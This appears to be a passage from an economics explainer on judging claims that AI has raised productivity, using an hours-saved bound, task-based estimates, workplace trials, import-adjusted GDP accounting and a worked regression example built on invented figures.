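In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research, Alex Imas (2026) reports that Jason Furman used to doubt that AI was visible in aggregate data and now thinks it may be contributing. One of Furman's reasons is that US productivity at the end of 2025 was 2.2% above the Congressional Budget Office's forecast from January 2020. Given the quarterly variation measured earlier, chance alone would typically move productivity by about 3.6% over those 24 quarters. Even if AI added exactly 2.2%, the observed gap would be only 1.2 times as likely as under chance alone. Furman's other reason, the growing number of studies of individual businesses, deserves more weight.

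Ratios can be multiplied together only when the findings are independent once we know whether the effect is real. Ten independent findings, each with a ratio of 1.2, would give a combined ratio of 6.2. Ten regressions on the same two rising series would still give a combined ratio of about 1.2.

### The hours-saved bound

A claimed effect also has to be a possible size. AI can help only in the hours when people use it, so a rough limit on the gain in output per hour is

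gain ≈ h × g

where h is the share of working hours that AI assists and g is the time saved per assisted hour. Bick, Blandin and Deming, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, measure the product directly. They ask users how many more hours they would have needed last week to do the same work without AI. Someone who worked 40 hours and would have needed 41 produced 2.5% more per hour. Averaged over all workers, with non-users counted as zero, the saving was 2.17% of hours in the second quarter of 2026, up from 1.41% in the fourth quarter of 2024. With h at the 6.3% given by the FRED Blog, g is about 34%.

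The 2.17% is the total gain since generative AI came into use, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years from ChatGPT's release. If productivity growth averaged 2.4% over that time, against 1.5% in 2007–2019, the extra growth adds up to about 3.2%. Time savings could account for at most about two-thirds of it. Brynjolfsson put productivity growth in 2025 at 1.3 points above its average for the past decade, but hours saved rose by only 0.6 points that year.

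To convert hours saved into output, Bick and his co-authors first weight each hour by the worker's wage, which raises the figure because AI users earn more than average. They then multiply by labour's share of production costs, because extra effective labour raises output less than proportionately when buildings and equipment stay the same. According to the St. Louis Fed, hours savings of 1.4% in late 2024 implied a productivity gain of 1.1%. At the same ratio, hours savings of 2.17% imply a productivity gain of 1.7%.

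The second adjustment may be too strict in the long run, since firms can add equipment. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) estimated a gain of 2.0% without the adjustment and 1.2% with it. Without the adjustment, the 1.7% estimate rises to about 2.8%. For AI to have already raised US productivity by 10%, there would therefore have to be a source of gains several times as large as the time savings that workers report.

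Calling this figure a bound assumes that the workers' answers are accurate and that they spend all the saved time on more work. The St. Louis Fed's *Generative AI, Productivity and the Future of Work* (2025) notes that some may ease up instead, particularly if their employers do not know they use AI. It also describes two gains that the survey does not measure. Workers may produce better work in the same time, and firms may automate whole tasks and lay off the people who did them, leaving nobody in those jobs to report hours saved. If firms had automated tasks that used to take 1% of all working hours, the bound would be about one percentage point too low.

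The bound will also change as people use AI more. Bick and colleagues found that 45% of workers used it for their jobs by May 2026, but fewer than 3% of job tasks had adoption rates above 50%. Workers with at least six months' experience used it for more of their tasks. In a hypothetical version of the 2025 model, where AI assisted 34% of working time and was much more productive, the gain rose from 2.0% to 27.2%. So the bound can be evidence against a claim about what AI has done so far, but not against a forecast for 2035.

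### Estimates based on Hulten's theorem

Economists have used similar arithmetic to predict AI's effect. Charles Hulten's 1978 theorem applies to an efficient, competitive economy. If one activity becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity rises by the cost saving times that activity's share of GDP. Workers and capital also move between activities, but for small changes this adds too little to include in the calculation.

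Daron Acemoglu applied the theorem to AI in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He assumed that AI could perform or assist 19.9% of US tasks, weighted by wages, and that using it would be profitable in 23% of those. It would cut labour costs in the affected tasks by 27%, and labour made up about 53% of total costs. The product is

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 ≈ 0.0065

or about 0.65%. Acemoglu's published ceiling was 0.66% over ten years.

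This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. The first two inputs imply that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade, but by mid-2026 it already assisted 6.3% of US working hours. The two measures differ, but adoption has clearly been faster than assumed. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more basic objection, that the paper claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact but excludes the most important channels.

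*Artificial Intelligence and Productivity in Europe* (Misch, Park and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund study, updated the method for 31 European countries. It combined published measures of what AI can do into 44 scenarios and estimated how adoption depends on wages and other conditions in each country. Its preferred scenario gives a productivity gain of 1.1% over five years, about 0.2 percentage points a year. The estimated gain for Luxembourg is about 2%, more than four times Romania's, because Luxembourg has higher wages and gets more of its output from industries such as finance.

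Misch and colleagues accept that the method captures small savings on existing tasks but not large changes such as new industries or faster scientific discovery. The inputs are also very uncertain. Misch and colleagues cite work by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel in which other assumptions in Acemoglu's framework raise the US estimate tenfold. McKinsey, using a different approach, envisaged gains of more than 35% for advanced economies over ten years. Almost any national claim would fall within this range, so falling within it lends a claim little support.

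### Workplace experiments

Randomized experiments avoid the problem of trending series. The researcher randomly assigns an AI tool to some workers and not others, so enthusiasm, skill and pay are the same in both groups on average. If the tool has no effect, any difference in output is due to chance. With 500 workers in each group and a standard deviation between workers of 50% of average output, the standard error of the difference is about 3%, so a gain of 15% would be easy to distinguish from chance. Permutation tests, which failed on random walks, work well here because shuffling the group labels repeats the random assignment.

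Imas summarises more than a dozen such studies. Kevin Zheyuan Cui and colleagues combined three trials covering nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who used an AI coding tool completed 26% more proposed code changes, although their build success rate fell by 5.5 percentage points. In a Swedish trial, AI-supported breast cancer screening cut the number of scan readings by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

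A staged rollout can also create a useful comparison without random assignment. One large software firm introduced an AI assistant for its 5,172 customer-support agents in stages, so Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond could compare, within the same month, agents who had it with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved about 15% more issues an hour, and the least experienced resolved 30% to 35% more.

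Some trials did not find a benefit from AI. A trial by the research organisation METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks in software they knew well, and they took 19% longer when they could use AI. Afterwards, they believed it had made them 20% faster. The trial was small and used 2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about programming now. But it is directly relevant to the hours-saved bound, which depends on users judging their own time savings correctly. In a five-month trial with 640 small-business owners in Kenya, an AI adviser had no significant average effect on revenue or profit.

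These trials give very high likelihood ratios for claims about the tasks they tested. Their ratios for claims about the national economy are much lower, because faster tasks do not raise output in proportion. Suppose a developer spends 30% of her week writing code, AI raises her coding output per hour by 26%, and meetings and reviews take as long as before. Her total output then rises by

1/(0.7 + 0.3/1.26) − 1 ≈ 6.6%

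Her firm gains less than that if code reviewers cannot keep up, and the country gains only if other firms use the tool as effectively as hers does.

Studies of whole firms include these frictions. Iñaki Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that adopting AI raises a firm's labour productivity by 4%, using a survey of more than 12,000 European firms and an instrument based on comparable US firms. If adopters produced 40% of Europe's output, its productivity would be about 1.6% higher. The estimate requires a valid instrument but does not rely on two national series rising together.

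### AI investment, imports and GDP growth

Economists can split a country's GDP growth by type of spending. This differs from growth accounting, which splits growth into the contributions of labour, capital and total factor productivity. GDP is consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. The contribution of AI investment to growth, in percentage points, is therefore

100 × (ΔI − ΔM) / GDPₜ₋₁

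where I is AI investment and M is imports of AI equipment, both adjusted for inflation. Suppose GDP is $30,000 billion and AI investment rises by $300 billion, of which $200 billion goes on imported servers. The contribution is 1 point before subtracting imports and 0.33 points after.

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) calculates how much technology investment contributed to US growth in 2025 after subtracting imports. In the first quarter, this investment added more than 1 percentage point to annualised growth before imports were subtracted, but only about 0.3 points after. The net contributions in the second and third quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. Over the first half of the year, the net contribution averaged 0.45 points, or about 28% of the 1.6% growth. Furman's widely quoted figure of about 90% did not subtract imports.

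Another method adds up what the technology industries produced. Using it, Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that these industries contributed 0.5 and 0.7 points in the first two quarters, nearly 40% of growth. Neither method isolates AI, because the official categories include ordinary laptops and office software. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) also has to use broad "AI-related" categories of hardware, software, research and data centres.

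Imports also complicate more recent figures. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports an estimate by Federal Reserve Board economists that AI spending added 0.73 points to growth of 2.1% in the first quarter of 2026. Net imports of computers and parts subtracted 0.45 points. The article's wording suggests that the 0.73 is already net of imports, but if it is not, the contribution could be as low as 0.28 points.

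Deciding which imports count as AI-related is also a matter of judgement. The Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips* describes research that used a language model to pick out 645 product codes as highly relevant to AI. One of them is refined copper, which is used in data centres but also in houses and cars. Imports of goods under these codes were 111% higher in January 2026 than their monthly average in 2023.

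To know what AI investment caused, an economist has to estimate what GDP would have been without it, which even a precise accounting contribution doesn't do. If a company spends an extra $50 billion on data centres and cuts $30 billion from its other domestic projects, the AI contribution is $50 billion, but total investment has risen by only $20 billion. Without the data centres, the builders and electricians might also have worked on something else. The accounting can also understate AI's effect. If AI raises share prices and shareholders spend more, this method counts that spending as a contribution from consumption.

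The contribution also does not measure productivity, which Carpinelli and colleagues explicitly leave out of their study. They point out that AI servers become obsolete quickly. GDP includes the cost of replacing them, so a country can have high AI investment every year while its net income rises much less.

### One claim from start to finish

The figures below are invented. An economist in a small Nordic country regresses GDP on AI investment for 2012–2023 and concludes that AI investment drives growth. The last column shows a placebo, a series that the reader has no reason to think drives GDP as much as AI investment does.

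| Year | GDP (billion kroner) | AI investment (billion kroner) | Adults with smartphones (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,000 | 1 | 46 |
| 2013 | 1,020 | 1 | 55 |
| 2014 | 1,030 | 1 | 62 |
| 2015 | 1,060 | 2 | 69 |
| 2016 | 1,080 | 3 | 74 |
| 2017 | 1,090 | 3 | 79 |
| 2018 | 1,120 | 4 | 83 |
| 2019 | 1,140 | 5 | 87 |
| 2020 | 1,120 | 6 | 89 |
| 2021 | 1,160 | 8 | 91 |
| 2022 | 1,180 | 10 | 93 |
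| 2023 | 1,190 | 12 | 94 |

The correlation between GDP and AI investment is 0.93. The slope is 16, with a t-statistic of 8.3 and a p-value of about one in 100,000. A reader can check the claim in this order:

1. Work out the size of the claimed effect. AI investment rose by 11 billion kroner. At a slope of 16, that explains 177 billion of the 190 billion rise in GDP, leaving almost nothing for education, other investment or population growth.

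2. Compare it with the hours-saved bound. An extra 177 billion would make GDP about 17% higher than it would otherwise have been. That is eight times the 2.17% of hours that Americans reported saving in 2026, when AI was in much wider use than in most of these years. The claimed size is not credible, though a smaller effect might be.

3. Allow for the accounting link. Because GDP includes domestic AI investment, a slope of up to 1 could arise automatically. It matters little here, but it could explain the whole result in a study that found a slope of 0.8.

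4. Check the errors. The Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.54, and for 12 observations anything below 0.97 is evidence of autocorrelation. The p-value is therefore unreliable.

5. Try the placebo. Smartphone ownership has a correlation of 0.97 with GDP, higher than AI investment does. Smartphones may have raised output a little, so one placebo does not settle the matter. A better test uses many rising series, chosen before looking at their correlations. If 50 out of 100 match GDP at least as closely as AI investment does, the probability of the finding without an AI effect is about 0.5, which supplies the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

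6. Repeat the regression on yearly changes. The correlation falls to 0.25 and the slope to 5, with a standard error of 6.5. The 95% interval runs from about −10 to 20, so it includes both zero and 16. The formula for the likelihood ratio gives 0.3 for a slope of 16, which is moderate evidence against an immediate effect of that size. A delayed effect could still be missing from this regression.

7. Find out what else the economist tried. If she also tested patents, start-ups and research papers, a significant result for investment is even less surprising.

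8. Test the claim on later data. Suppose AI investment rises to 15 billion kroner in 2024 and 19 billion in 2025. A slope of 16 predicts that GDP will rise by 48 and then 64 billion. The average past rise, with no use of AI data, predicts 17 billion each year. If GDP actually rises by 20 and 15 billion, the simple average does far better. Yearly changes in GDP typically vary by about 16 billion, so chance is unlikely to explain the AI model's misses of 28 and 49 billion.

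The later data are strong evidence against a slope of 16, but they don't show that AI had no effect. Suppose instead that AI investment had raised GDP by 1% by 2023, a slope of about 1.1. The likelihood ratio for this effect relative to no effect is 1.1 from the yearly changes and just under 1 from the two later years, after allowing for slightly slower growth from other causes. A reader who previously thought a 1% gain was as likely as no gain should still think so.
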